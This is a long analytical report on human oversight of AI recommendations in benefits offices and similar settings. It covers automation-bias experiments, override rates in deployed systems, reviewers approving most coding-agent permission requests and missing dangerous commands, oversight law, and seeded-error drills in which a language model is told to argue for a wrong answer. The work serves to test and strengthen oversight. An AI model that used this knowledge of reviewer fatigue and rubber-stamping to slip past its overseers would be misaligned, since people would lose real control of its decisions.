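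Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages probably understate the effect of a single error. If the physicians with flawed advice did as well as the comparison group on the three cases without planted errors, they scored about 28 points lower on each of the other three. Some may also never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from help that the other physicians did not receive.

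The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to bad advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant took the course, as planned in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025). Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or more.

Measuring the course's effect would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered scores by 20 points among untrained physicians and 14 among trained ones, the course would have prevented 6 points of the loss. An office can use the same design by training a randomly chosen half of its officers first and testing everyone on the same claims.

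*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial, has the same limitation. All 58 physicians who completed it had received AI training, but only some had access to a language model. Those with access scored 27.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Because both groups were trained, this difference measures the value of access to the model rather than of training, although the abstract presents it as evidence of a critical need for AI education. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so trained physicians still failed to get the full benefit of its advice.

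In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, which suggests that students could tell when it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. Every student received the lecture, so this study can't measure the effect of training either.

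Reviewers with AI literacy can still benefit from a better display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a traffic-light display helped physicians who had AI training.

### Practice with the system's own errors

A general course can teach that a model makes mistakes, but an officer also needs to know what those mistakes look like. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people learn this better by experiencing failures than by hearing about them. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and recent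 readings.

During training, all participants heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for one group. For the other group, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told participants which faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last fault.

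| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

People who had practised with missed faults were much less likely to make the first omission error. The percentages fit 2 of 11 people making the error in this group and 8 of 10 in the other, which implies a reduction of 62 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 19 to 81). The practised group also checked the readings more often while no alarm was sounding, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

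By the second missed fault, the other group had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The main benefit of practice was therefore that people could learn the lesson without a real failure. This could matter more in a benefits office than in the simulator, where a neglected fault soon pushed the spacecraft into a critical state. An officer who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about the mistake.

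Practice with missed faults did nothing to prevent commission errors. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training and later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which part of a system is unreliable rather than becoming wary of all of it, so training has to include every important kind of error.

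On earlier faults, participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Yet about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. Practice should therefore include interpreting the evidence as well as looking at it.

None of this shows how long the lesson lasts in ordinary work. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people used an automated aid before it failed, and found that failures affected behaviour more than good experiences did. A lesson might therefore survive a run of correct recommendations. But an officer may see hundreds of them before the next error, so the office would need to test officers again after several months.

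A benefits office could build a practice set from past claims with known answers. Some claims would come with a wrong recommendation, such as a refusal based on the insurance payment, and others would have a problem that the software failed to flag, such as a missing tenancy agreement. Officers would decide each claim and then see the answer and the evidence for it. Most of the recommendations should be right, because a set full of errors could teach officers to override everything. The office should measure how often officers catch errors and how often they override correct recommendations, before and after the practice.

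### Does professional experience protect reviewers?

Years of practice might help reviewers resist automation bias in a way that a short course cannot. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten early-stage radiology residents with ten advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 fictional breast scan reports, along with an AI's estimates of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. The researchers deliberately made some of the estimates wrong.

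| Correct recommendations for next steps | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Accuracy fell by 32.0 points among early-stage residents (95% confidence interval 17.3 to 46.7) and by 1.3 points among advanced ones (−8.5 to 11.2). These intervals are probably too narrow because they appear to treat each resident's 15 answers as independent. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers, advanced residents had about 91% lower odds of following a wrong estimate (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30).

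This is promising, but the test favoured experienced readers. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents read written findings instead of interpreting images. When reading real mammograms, even the very experienced radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The early-stage residents also struggled when the AI was right, putting only 44% of the cancers into the correct BI-RADS group, compared with 84% for the advanced residents. The study had no round without AI, so it is hard to separate deference to the AI from weaker medical knowledge.

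Even when residents correctly classified a case that the AI got wrong, they followed the AI's estimate in their recommendation for the patient 19.4% of the time. Similarly, an officer might recognise that a claimant's income is below the limit and still confirm the refusal.

The experiment tested commission errors, but experience may not protect against omission errors. In a 1998 study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report. This finding fits Bainbridge's argument about reliable systems.

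Keeping AI away from beginners would also lose some of its benefits. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), decision support appeared to help inexperienced clinicians most. However, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and only 40.0% when it did not. An office could instead have new officers first decide practice claims without the model, so that they learn the job before they come to rely on its recommendations.

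### Measured effects and how long they lasted

| Study | Training | Sample | Outcome | Effect (95% interval) | When measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson and colleagues | Implicit association test | 528 people | Choice of candidates who go against stereotypes | About 13 points higher; no interval reported, no pairwise difference significant | Same session |
| Skitka | Warning about automation bias | 144 students | Commission errors, out of six | 1.25 fewer (0.4 to 2.1)* | Same session |
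| Skitka | Warning about automation bias | 144 students | Omission errors, out of six | No significant effect | Same session |
| Mosier and colleagues (2001) | Training on automation bias | Professional aircrews | Errors with automation | No detectable effect | During the experiment |
| Morewedge and colleagues | Game about general biases | Participants in two experiments | Measured bias, without automated advice | At least 32% lower, then at least 24% lower | Immediately, then at least two months later |
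| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | 20-hour AI literacy course | 44 physicians, all trained | Reasoning score with flawed advice, compared with sound advice | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7); effect of the course unknown | After the course |
| Bahner and colleagues | Practice with missed faults | 23 students | Overlooking the first missed fault | 62 points lower (19 to 81)* | Same session |
| Bahner and colleagues | Practice with missed faults | 23 students | Overlooking the second missed fault | No clear difference | Later in the same session |
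| Bahner and colleagues | Practice with missed faults | 23 students | Accepting a wrong diagnosis | No difference | End of the same session |

*Approximate intervals calculated from the published means or percentages.

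## Giving reviewers the time, authority and legal standing to override

A trained officer can spot a wrong refusal and still confirm it, because a daily target leaves two minutes for each claim or a manager questions every override. Records from several deployed systems show how rarely reviewers disagree with the AI and how fast they decide, but these figures are easy to misread.

### What a low override rate can mean

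A low override rate, say 1%, may mean that the model is very good or that the officers are very inattentive.

| Per 1,000 claims | Accurate model, careful officers | Poor model, inattentive officers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 200 |
| Correct overrides | 9 | 8 |
| Mistaken overrides | 1 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions left | 2 | 194 |

To tell the two apart, an inspector needs to know how often the model is wrong. If that isn't known, it helps to know how long reviewers spend on a case, whether they open the file, and what happens to them when they disagree with the model.

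### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The software scored each person on 24 items, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most regular help. Counsellors had the power to change the result.

Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, so many knew how. The software asked for a typed justification and warned counsellors that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect those changes.

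Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.)

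Still, the 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, because they also chose which answers to enter. The unemployed person could not see the list of permitted answers. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors entered "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Another workaround was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, describe such workarounds among staff who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly.

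An office that makes overrides unpleasant may therefore lead staff to change the data they enter instead, which leaves no trace of the override. The person affected then has even less chance of challenging it. In Poland, people could not appeal against a profile at all.

### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will suffer further abuse. An officer enters the victim's answers to a series of questions, and the resulting score helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can overrule the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

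This 95% figure may describe how police worked more than a decade ago. The EDPS presents it as the finding of an external audit, but that audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), took it from a 2014 study, as did AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes it to officials, who may have been repeating the same study.

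It also does not show that officers should have disagreed more often. About 8% of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk reported further harm, as did 14% of those rated at low risk. An officer who accepted such a rating would usually have been right, but the exceptions could be fatal. A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk. About 85% of all active cases had those ratings in late 2024, so the scores probably did contain some information about who was in danger.

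Spain's Interior Ministry dismissed the Eticas audit because it rested on 31 interviews, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. That is a fair criticism of the audit's findings about victims' experiences, but it doesn't apply to the 95% figure, which came from a different source.

In January 2025 the government announced an updated system that requires police to enter more information and can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. These changes may improve the scores, but they don't by themselves give officers more time or authority to question a score.

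### Insurance denials in the United States

Time per case can be stronger evidence than an override rate. The American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to check the diagnosis on a claim against a list of conditions for which the company would cover a given test. If the diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial.

Internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, while even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

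Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as simple code matching, with no AI, that speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. The company also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care.

If the records are accurate, the doctors cannot have considered each patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. We cannot tell from this how many denials were wrong, since a mismatch between codes may be a good reason not to pay. One patient, himself a physician, appealed against the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so appeals could not make up for the missing review.

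### Targets and workload

Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Its dashboards in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, according to an article reposted by the campaign group PNHP. Doctors complained that they could not do the work properly in that time.

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar problem. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices and could in theory stop a wrong one. But the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, because internal targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

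These are case histories, so they can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of poor training or bad software. The EDPS also cites work on aviation that concludes time pressure makes automation bias worse, and Eticas mentions research suggesting that Spanish police question VioGén less when their workload rises. But none of these sources measures how many more errors reviewers catch when they have, for example, ten minutes instead of five.

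### Making reviewers accountable

An office might instead tell officers that they must answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this on students working with an automated aid. Automation bias fell among those accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. In the study, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but holding students accountable removed the difference.

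Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to how they performed in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and those pilots may be more careful people. Pilots also answer for the safety of real flights, so the experiment may have added little to the responsibility they already felt. The same could be true of experienced benefits officers.

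The effect of accountability also depends on what reviewers are accountable for. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with AI recommendations, some from a system designed to reduce bias and some from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If an office mainly rewards speed, more accountability could make its reviewers faster instead of more careful.

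Accountability can also be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer who has two minutes per claim and no access to the bank statements can't reasonably be blamed for an error that only the statements would reveal.

A sensible form of accountability is to have a supervisor examine a random sample of each officer's decisions, acceptances as well as overrides.

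### Paying for vigilance when errors are rare

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by the business scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that accountability gets more expensive as the model improves. When an AI seldom fails, people must put effort into checking outputs that are almost always correct, so an organisation has to pay much more to keep them checking.

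A simplified example shows why. Suppose a careful check costs an officer effort worth £1, and the office can't see whether the officer made it. The office pays a bonus on each claim, but withholds it if the officer let an error through. For simplicity, assume that every error eventually comes to light and that a careful check always finds it. If the model is wrong on a share e of claims, skipping the check puts the bonus at risk only on that share. Checking is worth the officer's while only if

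bonus ≥ £1 / e.

If the model is wrong on 10% of claims, the bonus has to be £10 per claim. If the model is wrong on 1%, the bonus has to be £100 per claim, which no benefits office would pay.

A reward for each confirmed catch would cost less. It would still have to be £100 at an error rate of 1%, but the office would pay it on only one claim in a hundred, or £1 per claim on average. But the office would have to determine which overrides were correct, and penalise mistaken ones so that officers did not override just in case.

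According to Wharton, an organisation facing these costs may rationally accept the AI's occasional failures, delay adopting better AI, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A better solution is a model with predictable weaknesses. If officers know that the software often misreads the income of self-employed claimants, they can concentrate on those claims, where errors are common enough to be worth checking for.

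### Approving the actions of AI agents

Programmers now do a similar review many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe and routine, so the figure is as ambiguous as Poland's 0.58%.

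A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the developer blog Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over the session. Anthropic has since made this classifier the default on several of its plans, though it remains optional for enterprise customers.

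The decline is good evidence that repeated requests wear people down. The comparison between people and the classifier is less complete because it covers only catch rates. A fair comparison would also include the share of safe commands each blocked. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and click through requests by reflex. That may be partly right, but users can also reject a harmless plan because they want something else. The gap still suggests that a benefits office could ask officers for one considered decision on a claim, instead of a separate confirmation of every figure the software extracted.

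### What the law requires

Several laws now distinguish real human review from a formality. The reviewer's position matters under all four in the table, but their tests and start dates differ.

| Law | What it asks of human involvement | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A real influence on the decision, by someone with the authority and competence to change it | In force since 2018 |
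| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system that people can oversee and override, and overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Original start date August 2026 for most high-risk systems; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | In force since February 2026 |
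| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | A person who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist, for example where a law authorises the decision, but they come with safeguards. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who does nothing. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a document from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes European guidelines under which oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Article 22 applies whether or not the software uses AI, so simple scoring rules can fall under it.

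The EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA produced credit scores, and banks used them to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A benefits office whose officers nearly always follow a score therefore can't assume that an officer's signature takes the decision outside Article 22. But the ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it is less clear how it applies when the same office runs the model and employs the reviewer.

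Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, to design them so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign suitable people to this work. An office in the EU should check the start date in the latest version of the Act, because a postponement affects when these duties apply to it. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

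The UK's 2025 Act lets organisations make more decisions automatically than the GDPR does, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision can still contest it and ask for human intervention. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The more an officer's decision depends on a score, the harder it is to call the officer's involvement meaningful.

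California's privacy regulations cover significant decisions by businesses, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, but not decisions by government agencies. If a business's reviewers meet all three conditions in the table, its software falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Since January 2025, a separate state law has allowed only licensed health professionals to deny cover on grounds of medical necessity.

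### Checking a workflow

The EDPS paper draws four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use their power, and intentions that fit the role. The paper does not interpret the law, but together with the legal tests, these conditions suggest five things to check in a benefits office.

| Condition | What to check | Warning sign |
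| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the evidence | Officers can open the original documents and call the claimant before deciding | The screen shows only the score and extracted figures |
| Power to change the result | An officer's override takes effect, in either direction | A manager must approve overrides but not acceptances |
| Competence | Officers know the benefit rules and the model's common errors | Officers can't say what would make a recommendation wrong |
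| Time | The daily target allows for a full check of each claim | Median review time is shorter than it takes to read the file |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Appraisals treat well-founded overrides and acceptances alike | Officers who override often get worse appraisals, whatever the quality of their decisions |

To check whether officers have enough time, the office can ask several experienced officers to review a few dozen claims thoroughly and record how long they take. If a thorough review takes 15 minutes, an officer with seven hours for casework can do 28 a day. A target of 60 leaves seven minutes per claim, which is too little for a full review, even if the office's written policy requires one. The office can hire more officers, lower the target or send fewer claims for human review.

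Penalties are harder to detect, because a manager can discourage overrides without writing anything down. An office can survey officers anonymously, asking whether they have ever confirmed a recommendation they thought was wrong, and why. In Poland, offices would probably have learned more from the answers than from the override log.

If a workflow fails these checks, the office should stop counting on the review as a safeguard. The EDPS recommends that wherever reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation presume the system is making the decisions and oversee it accordingly.

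### Do these laws ask for the impossible?

Green (2022) objects in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the evidence suggests most people cannot provide the oversight such laws require. He argues that requiring it anyway makes flawed systems look safe enough to use.

An experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) gives this some support. In it, 292 students predicted other people's scores on a maths test, with help from an algorithm or from other people. The students were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its estimates than when they had to leave the prediction entirely to it, but the predictions became less accurate. However, the students knew little about the people they were judging, so they had less to contribute than an officer who can phone the claimant.

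Reviewers can catch errors when they have their own evidence and a real opportunity to disagree. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County and the physicians in the mock intensive-care ward had both. But the screeners still let through more than half of the wrong flags, so these conditions don't make oversight reliable.

Another reply is that these laws place most of their demands on organisations. They require the organisation to provide authority, competence and information, which it can do, rather than requiring an officer to notice every mistake. Green himself proposes putting more of the burden on organisations. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve its use.

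The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS summarises, would design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes fail. His proposals include rotating reviewers, having several people share decisions, and publishing how well reviewers perform in tests.

Green's objection is strongest against a rule that any person with an "override" button would satisfy. It is weaker against the tests in these four laws, but none of them sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Officers with time, training and full authority might still miss most of the model's errors. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, also finds that both EU laws fall short on the quality of oversight. The EDPS calls for standard ways to measure it. Until regulators agree on some, each office has to decide how many errors its reviewers should catch and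 test whether they do.

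## Measuring whether reviewers catch the model's errors

Most review software logs how often each officer overrides the model, so the override rate is the easiest figure to report. On its own, it is almost useless for judging how many of the model's errors an officer catches. The agreement rate is no better, because it is 100% minus the override rate.

### Two reviewers and 1,000 claims

Suppose two officers each review the same 1,000 claims. They can only approve or refuse a claim, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. The model is wrong on 100 claims, so an officer who accepted every recommendation would be right 90% of the time.

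| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 60 | 150 |
| Agreement rate | 94% | 85% |
| Correct overrides | 40 | 60 |
| Mistaken overrides | 20 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% |
| Mistaken-override rate | 2.2% | 10% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 92% | 87% |

A manager who took frequent overrides as a sign of vigilance would praise B, whose decisions are worse than the model's own. High agreement is also a bad reason to praise A, because an officer who overrode 60 claims at random would have the same 94% agreement rate. That officer would fix about 6 errors and introduce 54, lowering accuracy to 85.2%.

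B also looks better on catch rate alone. It fixes 20 more errors than A but makes 70 more mistaken overrides, so it does less harm only if a missed error is more than 3.5 times as harmful as a mistaken override.

### Calculating discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory turns the two rates into separate measures of discrimination (d′) and criterion (c):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(mistaken-override rate)

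c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(mistaken-override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. Spreadsheets have a function for this.

| | z(catch rate) | z(mistaken-override rate) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A | −0.25 | −2.01 | 1.76 | 1.13 |
| Reviewer B | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

A d′ of 0 means the officer's overrides are no better than chance. If d′ is low, the manager should look at the evidence, the time allowed for each claim and the officer's training. A higher c means the officer is more reluctant to override. The manager can change c by altering the instructions, the effort an override takes or the behaviour that appraisals reward.

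A and B differ mainly in their criterion. The gap in c is about six times its standard error, while the gap in d′ is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance. If B kept the same discrimination but became as reluctant to override as A, B would catch 36% of errors and wrongly override 2.9% of right recommendations, and B's accuracy would rise from 87% to 91%. Giving B a reason to override less often would therefore help more than a course on reading claims.

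The formulas assume that the officer's evidence of an error follows one normal curve for right recommendations and another, with the same spread, for wrong ones. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts usually add half a case to each count. Still, c is worth calculating because accuracy alone may not reveal a shift in it, as happened in Benk and Miller's experiment on recommendations and explanations.

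### What a provisional decision adds

A let 60 errors through, but the catch rate can't show why. A may have misjudged the same claims the model got wrong, or may have reached the right answer and then changed it to match the recommendation. The office can tell these apart only if A recorded a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) defines four outcomes for cases where the provisional decision and the recommendation differ. The last column gives invented figures that match A's totals.

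| Outcome | Provisional decision | Recommendation | Final decision | Reviewer A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Correct self-reliance* | Right | Wrong | Right | 40 |
| *Over-reliance* | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| *Correct AI reliance* | Wrong | Right | Right | 100 |
| *Incorrect self-reliance* | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 20 |

On the other 830 claims, A and the model agreed from the start and A's decision did not change. They were both right on 780 and both wrong on 50. These claims provide no evidence about reliance, because A would have made the same decision whether A trusted the model completely or not at all.

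So A had already reached the wrong answer alone in 50 of the 60 errors A missed, and switched from the right answer to the model's in only 10. More confidence in A's own judgement could prevent only those 10. To catch the rest, A needs better evidence, for example from a call to the landlord. Another officer with the same override figures might have had enough evidence to reach the right answer alone on all 100 of the model's errors, but still switched to the model's answer on 60.

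Researchers summarise the four outcomes in two ratios. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the reviewer keeps a right provisional decision, out of those where that decision was right and the model was wrong. For A, this is 40 out of 50, or 80%. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects a wrong provisional decision, out of those where that decision was wrong and the model was right. For A, this is 100 out of 120, or 83%. Ideally, both would be 100%.

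*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on what to measure. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. A switched in 110 of 170 disagreements (65%), but the rate would be the same if most of those switches had been harmful.

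Even "over-reliance" has several definitions. Some researchers count every wrong recommendation that a person accepts, which would put A's over-reliance at 60%. Counting only cases where A started with the right answer gives 10 out of 50, or 20%. A formula in the appendix to the review divides the same 10 cases by all 170 disagreements, which gives 6%. An office that compares its reviewers with published results should check which denominator those results use. It should also be cautious about treating them as benchmarks, because 20 of the 22 experiments relied on lay participants or crowd workers.

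For numerical decisions, the usual measure is *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − provisional estimate| ÷ |recommendation − provisional estimate|

The review's appendix prints this fraction upside down. Suppose an officer provisionally sets a monthly award at £600, the model recommends £800 and the officer settles on £650. The officer has moved £50 of the £200 distance, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the recommendation, and 1 means the officer adopted it. If the provisional estimate equals the recommendation, the formula divides by zero, so cases of initial agreement are again uninformative.

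When people get advice from more than one source, researchers can estimate how much weight they give each. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts for a fictional city. When they saw recommendations from two supposed AI systems, they kept about a third of the weight on their first forecast. The weight doesn't measure how accurate the advice was, so it can't show whether a third was too little.

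The model can also influence provisional decisions. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with help from an AI, and noticed that repeated advice could affect the answers people gave before seeing the next recommendation. An officer who has read a thousand recommendations may have learned to anticipate the model's next one.

### Building seeded errors

Most of these measures require knowing the right answer, which an office may not learn for months, if at all. A *seeded error* is a case whose recommendation is known to be wrong, placed in the queue to test reviewers. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such tests and compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery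 shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider. Neither document reports results from a workplace.

A benefits office could build a test in six steps:

1. **Choose closed claims with a settled answer.** Two senior officers decide each claim without seeing the recommendation, and the office drops any claim on which they disagree. It then changes the names and dates so that nobody recognises the file.
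2. **Choose realistic errors.** The best source is the model's own past mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, including problems that it failed to flag. If the office is unsure how serious an error should be, it can use a range from subtle to obvious, as Hunter and colleagues suggest.
3. **Prepare the wrong recommendation.** The office can replay a past mistake exactly as it appeared. For a new one, it can instruct a language model to argue for the wrong answer. When Hunter and colleagues did this with GPT-4o Mini, it gave a plausible explanation for the wrong heart condition.
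4. **Add claims with right recommendations.** These should come from the same pool of closed claims. Without them, the office can't measure mistaken overrides, and an officer could pass by rejecting everything.
5. **Insert the claims at unpredictable times.** They should arrive through the usual queue, with the usual screen and deadline.
6. **Tell the officer the result.** The explanation should cover the evidence that revealed the error, and also any right recommendation that the officer rejected.

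Using closed claims prevents most of the possible harm, because no claimant is waiting for the decision. The office still has to make sure that test decisions don't trigger payments or letters. The software can attach a hidden marker to each test claim, and the payment and letter systems can reject anything that carries it. Each evening, someone can also compare the list of test claims with the day's outgoing decisions. If a test decision is among them, the office can stop the letter, or reverse the decision and contact whoever received it.

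Hunter and colleagues also consider altering the advice on live cases, which is more realistic but riskier. They recommend it only where the investigator can stop the drill before anyone is seriously harmed, and suggest letting some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

### How often to insert them, and how many

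Airports that run similar tests insert fictional threats into 1% to 4% of bags. If an officer reviews 28 claims a day and one contains a seeded error, the rate is 3.6%. If the model is wrong on 5% of ordinary claims, the seeded errors raise the share of wrong recommendations in the queue to about 8%. A much higher rate would make the test less realistic, because people notice errors more easily when they are common.

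To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the office needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

seeded errors. For a catch rate of 40% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 92. At one a day, that takes about 18 working weeks, and at 15 minutes a claim it uses 23 hours of the officer's time.

| Goal | Test claims needed |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate a 40% catch rate to within 10 points | 92 seeded errors |
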